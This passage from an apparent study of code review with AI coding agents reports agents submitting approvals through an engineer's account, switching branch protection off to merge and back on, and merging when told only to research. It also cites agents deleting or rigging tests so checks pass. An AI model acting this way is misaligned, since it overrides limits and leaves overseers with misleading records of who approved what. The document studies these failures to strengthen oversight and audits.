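For 71 of those 263 merges (27 percent), an agent session using Manji's account submitted the only valid approval. The other engineers' agents had marked 57 of those 71 changes as their own work. In those 57 cases, one agent helped write the change and another submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed two people.

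Manji decided on some of those 71 merges and had a session pass the decisions on, but left others to sessions with instructions to review the change critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided on each merge, or whether the number without a human decision was small or large.

The other 192 merges aren't proven to have had human approval either. Their approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer reported checking the findings and making the decision, but didn't claim to have read every line.

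The protection settings reliably caught changes made after approval. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and reviewers approved 83 of those again before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new revision only brought the branch up to date with the shared code. The same engineer described re-approving an unchanged set of edits as "close to zero effort". An approval can therefore be recorded for the correct revision even when the reviewer has barely examined it.

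### The gate check, step by step

Manji's check uses GitHub's stored records and doesn't assume that branch protection worked. In plain pseudocode, it looks like this:

```
For each merged pull request:

    final = the last revision in the pull request

    approved = yes, if an account other than the author's
                 - approved "final" before the merge,
                 - submitted no later review before the merge, and
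                 - had no one dismiss that approval
               otherwise no

    runs = runs of the required check on "final"
           that started before the merge

    if there are no runs:
        checked = no
    otherwise:
        latest = the run that started last
        checked = yes, if "latest" succeeded
                  and finished before the merge
                  otherwise no

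    pass if approved = yes and checked = yes
```

Suppose the shop runs it on two of Wilk's merges:

| | Returns advice | Refund wording |
|---|---|---|
| Final revision | R7 | R12 |
| Keane's approval | R7, at 14:20 | R11, at 10:15 |
| Required check on the final revision | Started 14:02, passed 14:09 | Started 10:21, passed 10:28 |
| Merge | 14:31 | 10:22 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The returns advice passes because Keane approved R7, the check succeeded on R7, and both happened before the merge. The refund wording fails for two reasons. Keane approved R11, but Wilk merged R12, and the check on R12 was still running at the time. The check succeeded six minutes later, too late to justify the merge.

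Full branch protection would have blocked the refund merge, so if the check fails, the shop should find out where protection was off or didn't apply. The check is slightly stricter than GitHub because it doesn't accept a skipped test. The shop can also run it regularly, since Manji needed only about a thousand read-only GitHub requests for all 786 pull requests.

The check would still pass the returns advice if an agent had used Keane's account. It would also miss a fault like the one in GitHub's merge queue, because it checks the last revision in the pull request, not the merged code.

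### Where the evidence was missing

From 28 September, 24 merges at Bashi AI failed the check, 18 in the transition period and six in the enforced period. Most of the 18 happened because agents switched a protection setting off, merged, and switched it back on, in one case within ten seconds. From 30 September, they did so under a recorded emergency change to fix security problems. Fourteen of the 18 received approval afterwards and four never did. The transcripts show that agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found, although the transcripts wouldn't show changes made on GitHub's website.

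On 1 October, with enforcement off, a merge script also misread the test results. It read the pull request's overall status instead of the required check on the exact revision, and the team's log recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the fourth was merged before its test started. Manji changed the script to read the named check.

All six failures in the enforced period involved branches that the protection didn't cover. Agents had built a redesign as a *stack*, a chain of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. One engineer approved all eight. Starting from the top, an agent then merged seven of them, each into the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so the agent merged six of the seven with approvals for earlier revisions, before their tests had started.

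The combined change then reached the main branch through the bottom pull request, but only after GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new revision and the test passed. Nothing unapproved got through, but nobody can tell from the records whether the engineer examined the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, as closely as its parts. GitHub now offers its own form of stack, still in public preview, which applies the main branch's rules to every pull request in the chain, according to GitHub's *About stacked pull requests*.

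Written instructions did little to prevent such problems. In August, an agent told to research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for the agents, but 35 of them had nothing in the software to enforce them. The main weakness, though, was that agents could use Manji's account to approve changes and to suspend the rule that required approval.

### Approvals with a condition attached

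GitHub does not support conditional approvals. On 16 October, just after the study period, one of Bashi AI's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request for one of them.

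Manji advises putting a condition in a request for changes rather than in an approval. If the condition applies to a later stage, such as testing the shop's refund alarm before release, the team can make it a required check at that stage. Bashi AI already required authors to resolve comments before merging, but that evidently didn't catch a condition written into an approval.

### What a SOC 2 auditor can learn

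Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Criterion CC8.1 expects the company to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but it doesn't require two people to review each change. Bashi AI chose to offer approvals from people who hadn't written the change as its evidence, and the value of that evidence depends on what an approval record can prove.

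| Auditor's question | What GitHub's records can establish | What they leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, revision and time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did the approval cover the merged version? | Whether the revisions match | How closely anyone examined a combined change |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result and time of each run | What the required check contained at the time |
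| Did anything bypass the rules? | The current settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged it? | The account and time | Whether a person or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

GitHub's *Repositories* (2025) says that administrators on the Enterprise plan can see the history of their rulesets, which gives larger customers a partial record of past settings. Bashi AI's plan didn't include access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct past settings from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

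Manji expects an auditor to test the changes in the company's five production releases. Of the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals, 43 had reached production by the end of the study, and an auditor would probably read those approvals as Manji's own. Manji proposes to disclose the practice and to keep a separate record showing that a person with authority was responsible for each decision. An auditor would treat the merges made while enforcement was off differently if somebody had approved them afterwards under a recorded emergency procedure.

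An agent must not be able to write the record of the human decision, or the record proves no more than the approvals did. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* notes that the Linux kernel project forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify their right to submit code. But the line is only text, so an agent that ignores the rule can still add it.

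Manji's proposal is easier to enforce. Each agent gets its own account, the code owners file lists only people, and a code owner must approve every merge. The file is necessary because, on GitHub, an agent that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Only people can change the protection settings, and no agent has access to an owner's account. Agents can still merge code. Clinton says an internal agent at Anthropic already merges more than half of all code, while engineers keep the final approval.

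Bashi AI hasn't tested most of these proposals, and no auditor has assessed its evidence. The study covers one firm with three engineers, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji also ran the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The 27 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to other companies. The underlying problem could arise wherever agents use people's accounts, and at Bashi AI agents were still working through Manji's account three days after the study period ended.

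## How human approval turns into rubber-stamping

Even if every approval at Bashi AI had come from a person, GitHub's records wouldn't show whether any of them had checked the changes closely enough to reject a bad one. Few reviewers decide to rubber-stamp changes. They usually start doing it because of working conditions that someone else set, and most of those conditions look harmless individually. The evidence is mixed on whether human review of agents' code has already become a formality, though Monperrus writes as if it has.

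### Nine minutes per change, then three

Suppose the online shop has three reviewers, each with two hours a day for reviews, or 360 minutes in total. If 40 changes arrive a day, each change gets 9 minutes. If coding agents raise the number to 120, each gets 3 minutes. Requiring two approvals per change halves the time for each reading, to 4.5 minutes at the lower volume and 1.5 at the higher.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* sets out a ten-minute routine that shows what reviewers miss when they have less time. The reviewer spends the first three minutes classifying the change by its size and the files it touches, then looking for weakened tests. The next two minutes are for finding new functions that duplicate existing ones, and the three after that are for following the most important path through the code from input to output. Security and missing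 evidence take up the rest. A reviewer with 9 minutes can do nearly all of this, but one with 3 minutes has to stop before following any of the program's logic, which GitHub calls the step "you can't skip".

If the shop's reviewers spend ten minutes on each change, they can handle 36 a day. If 120 arrive each day and the reviewers keep to that pace, the queue grows by 84 a day. After a five-day week, 420 changes are waiting, which is nearly 12 days' work. The shop could find seven more reviewers or ask its developers for fewer changes, but the only solution a reviewer can adopt without asking anybody is to read faster.

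Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found many practitioners describing this. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label a sample of 3,100, and built a theory of how coding agents change review. In the theory, a heavier load makes reviewers examine each change less closely and become less willing to do the job well. One practitioner wrote that an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint is "skimming, not reading". With two hours a day for reviews over a ten-day sprint, that engineer would have six minutes for each. The theory is based on what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim to have tested it.

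*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review rates in public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, and its results fit the theory. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests written without AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", people who merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell below 30 percent. The number of changes a person produces therefore seems to matter more than whether an AI helped to write them. There were only 42 fleet operators, though, and some may be senior developers whose colleagues would have let their changes through without review anyway.

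### Green tests and fluent code

A passing test run gives a reviewer good reason to worry less, but only about the faults that the tests cover. Suppose that 50 of the shop's next 1,000 changes contain a programming error and another 50 give customers wrong advice. The tests catch 90 percent of the programming errors and none of the wrong advice. Of the 955 changes that pass, 55 are still faulty, and 50 of those give wrong advice. A reviewer who takes a pass to mean that the whole change is sound will worry less about these remaining faults too.

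OpenAI did much the same with the GPT-4o update, even though its testers were uneasy. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which developers judged code by whether it was readable, looked plausible or passed tests, rather than whether it was correct.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Before putting effort into reviewing an AI-written pull request, respondents wanted it to have a clear purpose, a limited scope, an identifiable owner and some validation beyond the automatic tests. But they were describing how they would treat such a change, and people may set higher standards in a questionnaire than in a real review when short of time.

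A change can also pass because the agent that wrote it weakened the tests. GitHub warns that some agents delete tests, skip them or alter the test command so that it always succeeds. A reviewer who checks only whether the tests passed would approve such a change.

Fluent code causes a similar problem. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss argues that reviewers have always used small signs of human uncertainty to decide where to look. A vague variable name, for example, suggests that the programmer wasn't sure what the variable held, so the reviewer looks harder there. Generated code shows no such uncertainty, even where it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call this "surface plausibility" and theorize that it makes reviewers look less closely. GitHub cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code was more redundant than people's, but that reviewers felt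 better about approving it.

Other reviewers are sceptical of AI code. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample treats it like the work of an overconfident junior developer and reads every line "like it's a puzzle". In the theory, this kind of scepticism makes reviews deeper and slower, so sceptical reviewers need more time, which may not be in the time budget.

The shop's reviewers face the same difficulty with the assistant's answers. A wrong answer about returns is as polite and well organised as a right one, so when Moira Keane reads 60 changed answers, she has to compare each with the returns policy to find the wrong ones.

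### Faults too rare to keep anyone alert

Suppose again that one change in 100 is harmful and that a reviewer catches 30 percent of the harmful ones. At 40 changes a day, each of the shop's three reviewers handles about 13. Each sees a harmful change roughly every seven or eight working days and catches one about every five weeks. A reviewer who approved every change without reading it would still be right 99 percent of the time, and might not learn for months that one of the changes was harmful.

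*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites 2015 data from Microsoft in which only about 15 percent of review comments pointed to a possible defect. A reviewer can therefore do useful work every day and still get little practice at stopping a dangerous change.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The clearest recent evidence on rare faults comes from the permission prompts that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can show users before running a command. Accepting a prompt allows one action once, whereas a sign-off lets a new version reach customers. But the prompts are frequent and the commands are nearly always harmless, so they are useful for studying how people approve things out of habit.

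According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are safe, so a careful user would also accept nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They haven't lost the habit of refusing, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a fault.

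Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one of the permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. The testers also worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a real project. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing the prompts with auto mode, in which software decides whether each command is safe. Still, these weaknesses alone are unlikely to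 explain a figure as low as 13.6 percent.

The software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused six, about 5 percent. If the testers and the software had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but the testers seem to have been least helpful on the commands the software missed. A person who reviews only what passes an automatic check may therefore add less protection than their overall catch rate suggests.

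Many users had already stopped answering the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Running commands without approval is risky, but at least it doesn't create a misleading record of a person approving each one.

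### Following an earlier verdict

Reviewers have another reason to check a change less carefully when they know someone else has already examined it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the earlier reviewer is an AI. Their 29 participants, nearly all working developers, reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted faults. Participants did some reviews without an earlier review, some starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and some starting from a review that listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatically generated. The analysis compared 24 reviews of each kind.

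| Starting point | Planted faults in the review supplied | Planted faults in the final review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50 percent (median) |
| ChatGPT's review | 42 percent (average) | 50 percent (median) |
| Complete review | 100 percent | Usually 100 percent |

The developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 percent of its points on average and mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. They found very few planted faults beyond the 42 percent that ChatGPT had caught. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, and independently of it, they and ChatGPT together would have found about 71 percent (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). Some of the faults ChatGPT missed were serious, including one that made a program use base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

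These reviewers spent about as long as the unaided ones, partly because they had to check ChatGPT's points against the code. The AI review changed where they looked, so a team that measures only review time would miss the problem. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's findings only after they have written their own.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find many more of the planted faults. That would improve the final reviews, as the complete review did, but the person might add even less. The experiment also used programs of at most 528 lines, and most of the planted faults would have made the code harder to maintain without making it fail. The participants wrote reviews and didn't have to decide whether anything should go live.

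There is less evidence about deference to a human colleague. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*, which uses the company's own data from 2023 onwards, reports that 8.4 percent of merged pull requests had approvals from several reviewers, none of whom left a comment. The second approver may have relied on the first in many of these cases, but two people who each read a good change carefully would leave the same record.

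### The cost of refusing

Approving a change takes one click, but refusing it means explaining why, perhaps arguing with the author, and then reviewing the change again. If this takes half an hour, a reviewer who handles 120 changes a day loses the time for ten others. The author is also waiting, and may be a friend or a senior colleague. If the reviewer approves a bad change, the harm may appear months later or not at all, and somebody else will probably have to deal with it.

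Developers in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* were frustrated at waiting hours or days for formal approval of one- or two-line changes. Their frustration is reasonable when a change only corrects formatting, but a reviewer who gets used to approving such changes quickly may do the same with a short edit to the refund instructions. The study also found that senior engineers thought review was efficient only when the reviewer was at least as senior as the author. A junior reviewer with a vague doubt about a senior colleague's change therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet.

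The causes often work together. In a typical forgotten approval that Voss describes, the change is long, it is Thursday, two colleagues are waiting, and the tests have passed. A reviewer could resist any one of these pressures, but together they make approval the easy choice, and the reviewer may honestly believe that the tests and the colleagues' confidence were good enough reasons to approve.

### Approvals without comments

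Superficial review was common long before coding agents. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, a paper from the 2024 software maintenance conference ICSME, examined pull requests in five large software projects and found that 64.7 percent had reviews with no comments. The study calls a superficial review an "LGTM smell", from "looks good to me". The researchers judged a selection of reviews by hand and found this smell 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in those with comments.

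Neither the 64.7 percent nor the ratio of 3.5 is a rate of rubber-stamping. Calculating that rate from the ratio requires knowing how common superficial reviews are among those with comments. If 5 percent of commented reviews were superficial, 17.5 percent of comment-free ones would be too, and most comment-free approvals would have followed a real reading. If 20 percent of commented reviews were superficial, 70 percent of comment-free ones would be.

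The study also found that authors were more likely to add further changes after an approval without comments, so more of the final code could have escaped review. But the issues behind these pull requests did not reopen significantly more often. Reopened issues are a rough measure of harm, since many faults never lead to one.

Graphite's headline figure of 65 percent combines the 46 percent of merged pull requests that reviewers approved without comment with another 19 percent whose reviews contained fewer than three words in total. This is a different measure from the one behind the other result, so the close match between them is a coincidence and not confirmation.

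A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully. At Google, where the median change has 24 lines, a reviewer can study every line and find nothing wrong. The reviewer may also have discussed the change with a colleague in person or in a chat that GitHub doesn't record. A comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful either, because someone who skims a change can easily suggest a better variable name.

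### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Several studies have measured how often people review what coding agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same GitHub repositories, each with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's mark of interest in a project).

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
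|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI, as a share of those reviewed | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Reviewed by both, as a share of those reviewed | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| With any recorded human review, as a share of all | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People left a recorded review on almost the same share of pull requests by agents as by people, so these projects don't seem to have neglected agents' work in particular. But 26 percent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2 percent on pull requests by people. A person who gives such an instruction may have found a real fault, or may just be trying to get the work finished.

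Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, while the ICSME study would count the same silent approval as a review without comments. The 30 percent is a minimum for human involvement, and these data don't show how far above it the true figure lies.

The choice of repositories affects measured review rates just as much. When Duma and colleagues widened their sample from the shared repositories to every repository in their data with an agent's pull request, the share of those pull requests with a recorded review fell from 71 to 39 percent, and the share with an AI reviewer fell from 65 to 35 percent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports AI reviewers on only 8.8 percent of 2.83 million pull requests, and describes its counts as lower bounds. A figure for how many agent-written changes go unreviewed therefore means little without a description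 of the projects it covers.

People can disagree about whether a review is independent, because it depends on who counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories that contained work by both agents and people. In an average project, the developer who had started the agent was the only person in the discussion of 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests. If that developer counts as the author, someone independent took part in 25 percent of the agents' pull requests, compared with 48 percent of those written by people. If the agent counts as the author, the 25 percent rises to 66 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one for sign-off, because whoever instructs an agent should count as the author.

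### Which changes go unreviewed

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people were reviewing more of the agents' work over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which had stayed at about 14 percent. Many projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then brought it into their normal process.

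In projects that still merged some changes without review, how often agents' changes skipped human review depended on the type of change. The rate was 69 percent for changes to tests, 41 percent for refactoring (reorganising code without meaning to change what it does) and 25 percent for bug fixes. For changes by people, the rate varied less, from 8 percent for new features to 14 percent for the automatic build and test set-up. Agarwal and colleagues think that projects were sorting agents' changes by perceived risk.

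Skipping review may well be sensible for refactoring, which the existing tests cover better than they cover new behaviour, but it is harder to defend for changes to tests. Adding a test usually does little harm, and skipping its review saves time for riskier work. But a change can also remove or weaken existing tests, and such changes are among those that most need a person to review them. The 69 percent includes both kinds, so whether the projects used their reviewers well depends on how many of the unreviewed changes were of each kind.

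### Do reviewers become less careful?

The studies so far mostly record whether anybody reviewed a change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones. It covered 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents.

The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Most of the other reviews only contained comments and weren't refusals. Between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and the average number of comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think pull requests were waiting longer in a queue and then getting less attention.

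The study considered several other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' pull requests. Those pull requests had not become smaller. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell during the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A statistical model also linked the rise to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, which is some evidence against the explanation that the agents' code got better.

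Yu and colleagues acknowledge that approvals may have risen because the code improved, since they had no direct measure of its quality and the agents received updates during the study. They give weight to the finding that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but better code would produce the same pattern. Reviewers have to explain what is wrong when they ask for changes but often have nothing to explain when they approve, so fewer faults would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read just as carefully.

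Agarwal and colleagues contrast this apparent decline in care with their own finding that more of the agents' changes were getting a review. Both could be true. Suppose the shop's three reviewers skip half of the 80 daily changes and spend 9 minutes on each of the others. If they start reviewing 88 percent of the changes without spending more time in total, they have about 5 minutes for each. A manager who watches only the review rate would see an improvement, even though each review is shorter.

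The best evidence against widespread rubber-stamping comes from the discussions that reviewers do have. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. People's reviews of code written by agents ran to 11.8 percent more rounds of conversation than their reviews of code written by people, so the reviewers who discussed agents' code were evidently not just approving it.

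Developers also adopted 56.5 percent of the code changes that human reviewers suggested, but only 16.6 percent of those from AI reviewers. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85 to 87 percent ended after the first comment. Whatever the weaknesses of human review, developers seem to have found it more useful, or at least harder to ignore.

However, an approval without comments starts no conversation, so the data leave out the cases where rubber-stamping is most likely. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3 percent, involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The extra rounds may also be due more to the agents' failings than to the reviewers' care, since GitHub describes agents that answer a review but miss its point, so the reviewer has to explain again.

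A project could easily contain both kinds of reviewing, with long arguments over a few of the agents' changes and quick approval for the rest. Neither Yu's team nor Zhong's measured how many of the quickly approved changes were faulty, which a researcher would need to know to tell whether the quick approvals did any harm. If the agents' code improved as fast as approvals rose, the 400 reviewers could have been as careful in their last month as in their first.

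## Testing whether reviewers catch bad changes

To find out whether its reviewers stop bad changes, a team needs changes it already knows are bad. Most teams instead look at approval rates, review times and comment counts, because release tools collect these automatically. Careful reviewers can look worse on all three measures than reviewers who approve changes without really checking them.

### Why the usual figures mislead

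A reviewer's approval rate does not measure how well they catch harmful changes. Suppose two of the online shop's reviewers each review 1,000 changes, ten of them harmful, and each approves 970 (97 percent). One refuses all ten harmful changes and 20 good ones. The other refuses 30 changes at random, which stops an average of 0.3 harmful ones.

Frequent objections are weak evidence that a reviewer catches bad changes. On first review, an AI reviewer in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reported a problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 items. Nobody knew which of the 20 were actually faulty, so the study couldn't establish how many objections were right or how many faults the reviewer had missed.

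A reviewer can also identify a defect and still approve the change. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A test that only counts useful comments would score those 16 reviews as successes.

Review time is more informative, but still unreliable. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. Participants looked at the code labelled as AI-written for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements showed no change in thoroughness. The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults.

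By contrast, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people spent longer when they caught faults. In the study, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed, and participants fixed it in 28. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the fault and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time may have been spent on the fix. They also spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they caught the fault, compared with 43 percent when they missed it, so software that measures activity would have rated the successful reviews as less active.

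Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Planting known faults

A more direct test is to put known faults into the ordinary review queue and count how many the reviewers stop. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose this for AI laboratories, where people check a tiny share of what automatic monitors flag. They report that outside testers have planted failures to test the monitors, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who check the flags. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands applied the same idea, but to paid testers answering permission prompts.

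At the shop, the test could run like this:

1. Write down which faults reviewers should catch and what catch rate would be good enough.
2. Take 50 realistic changes and put one fault in each. Every faulty change must pass the automatic tests, because reviewers never see changes that fail them.
3. Have people who won't take part confirm that each fault is real and would matter.
4. Keep a sound version of each change. A reviewer may get the faulty version or the sound one, but never both.
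5. Put the faulty revisions on a list that the merge and release software refuses to accept, whatever approvals they receive.
6. Send the changes through the normal queue a few at a time, with the usual descriptions and test results.
7. Count a fault as caught only if the reviewer withheld approval because of it.
8. Tell the reviewer as soon as the decision is in, and remove the change.

*Tampered ML* (2026) has a good method for the third step. It put flaws into the designs of published machine-learning experiments, then showed people the original and altered designs side by side. Each person chose the sounder design, then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If the shop skips this step, it may mark reviewers wrong for approving an acceptable change.

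The scoring also needs a check, because a vague comment such as "refunds look risky" could match almost any defect. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), the judges who matched reviewers' findings to planted defects also received six sham defects per document. A judge who often matches findings to sham defects is giving credit too easily.

The fifth step matters most for safety. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that letting a failed check alter the live system "converts a test into an incident". The block must also apply at the merge, because other agents read the shared code and may copy what they find there. The same work describes an approval queue that failed its author's own audit because the queue's existence didn't prove that it controlled anything. So the shop should also refuse a harmless change in a copy of its release system and confirm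 that the change stays out.

### Forty out of fifty

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 40 of the 50 planted faults, or 80 percent. Another 50 faults of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If p is 0.8 and n is 50, the interval is 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67 to 89 percent. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take roughly 250 faults.

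The overall figure can hide large differences between kinds of fault:

| Planted fault | Caught | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund amount | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Wrong returns advice | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64–95% |
| Mislabelled training data | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% |
| All | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |

The shop has good reason to worry about the training data, but ten faults are too few to show how bad the problem is. The intervals also account only for chance, so the true catch rate could be below 67 percent if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones.

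### Good changes wrongly refused

A reviewer who refuses everything catches every fault, so the catch rate needs a second number beside it. Researchers on baggage screening, as in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, distinguish four outcomes of a decision. For a change, they are:

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty change | Hit | Miss |
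| Good change | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The name "correct rejection" is awkward here because the reviewer approves the change and rejects only the idea that something is wrong with it. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer refuses, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of good changes refused. Somebody who refused 80 percent of changes at random would have the same 80 percent hit rate as the shop's reviewers, but also an 80 percent false-alarm rate.

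Suppose the shop's reviewers refuse three of the 50 sound versions, or 6 percent, with an interval of about 2 to 16 percent. Among 1,000 real changes, ten of them harmful, they would stop eight of the harmful ones and refuse about 59 good ones. Nearly nine in ten refusals would be mistaken. That may be acceptable when a bad change could cost $50,000, but authors will soon start disputing every refusal.

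A refusal should count as a false alarm only after somebody has checked that the change was sound. Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that their projects had already merged, and some of those refusals may have been right. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier test of AI reviewers and found that, for one of the benchmarks, the software meant to verify the programs had never run the checks. With corrected labels, the AI reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9 percent when they also had to explain and fix the code.

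### Rare faults are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat inflated.

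The two rates together can separate ability from readiness to refuse. A common measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z now converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the shop's reviewers, with 80 and 6 percent, d′ is 0.84 + 1.55, or about 2.4. Reviewers who catch 60 percent and wrongly refuse 1.6 percent also score about 2.4 (0.25 + 2.14). They are just as good at recognising faults but want more evidence before refusing. More training in recognising faults might do little for them.

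A test in which half the changes are faulty will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch faults in normal work. The shop handles about 200 changes a week, so planting two a week would keep the planted faults at 1 percent of changes, and planting all 50 would take about six months. If one real change in 100 is also harmful, even this low rate doubles the number of faults that reviewers see.

Planting known bad changes may itself help reviewers catch real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the displays. When the researchers added known targets, either scattered among the other displays or in a block halfway through, the students found more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit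 for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the added ones. If the shop plants only wrong refund amounts, its reviewers may get better at checking refunds but not advice.

Earlier results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did no better than having two people examine each image.

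### False weapons at airports

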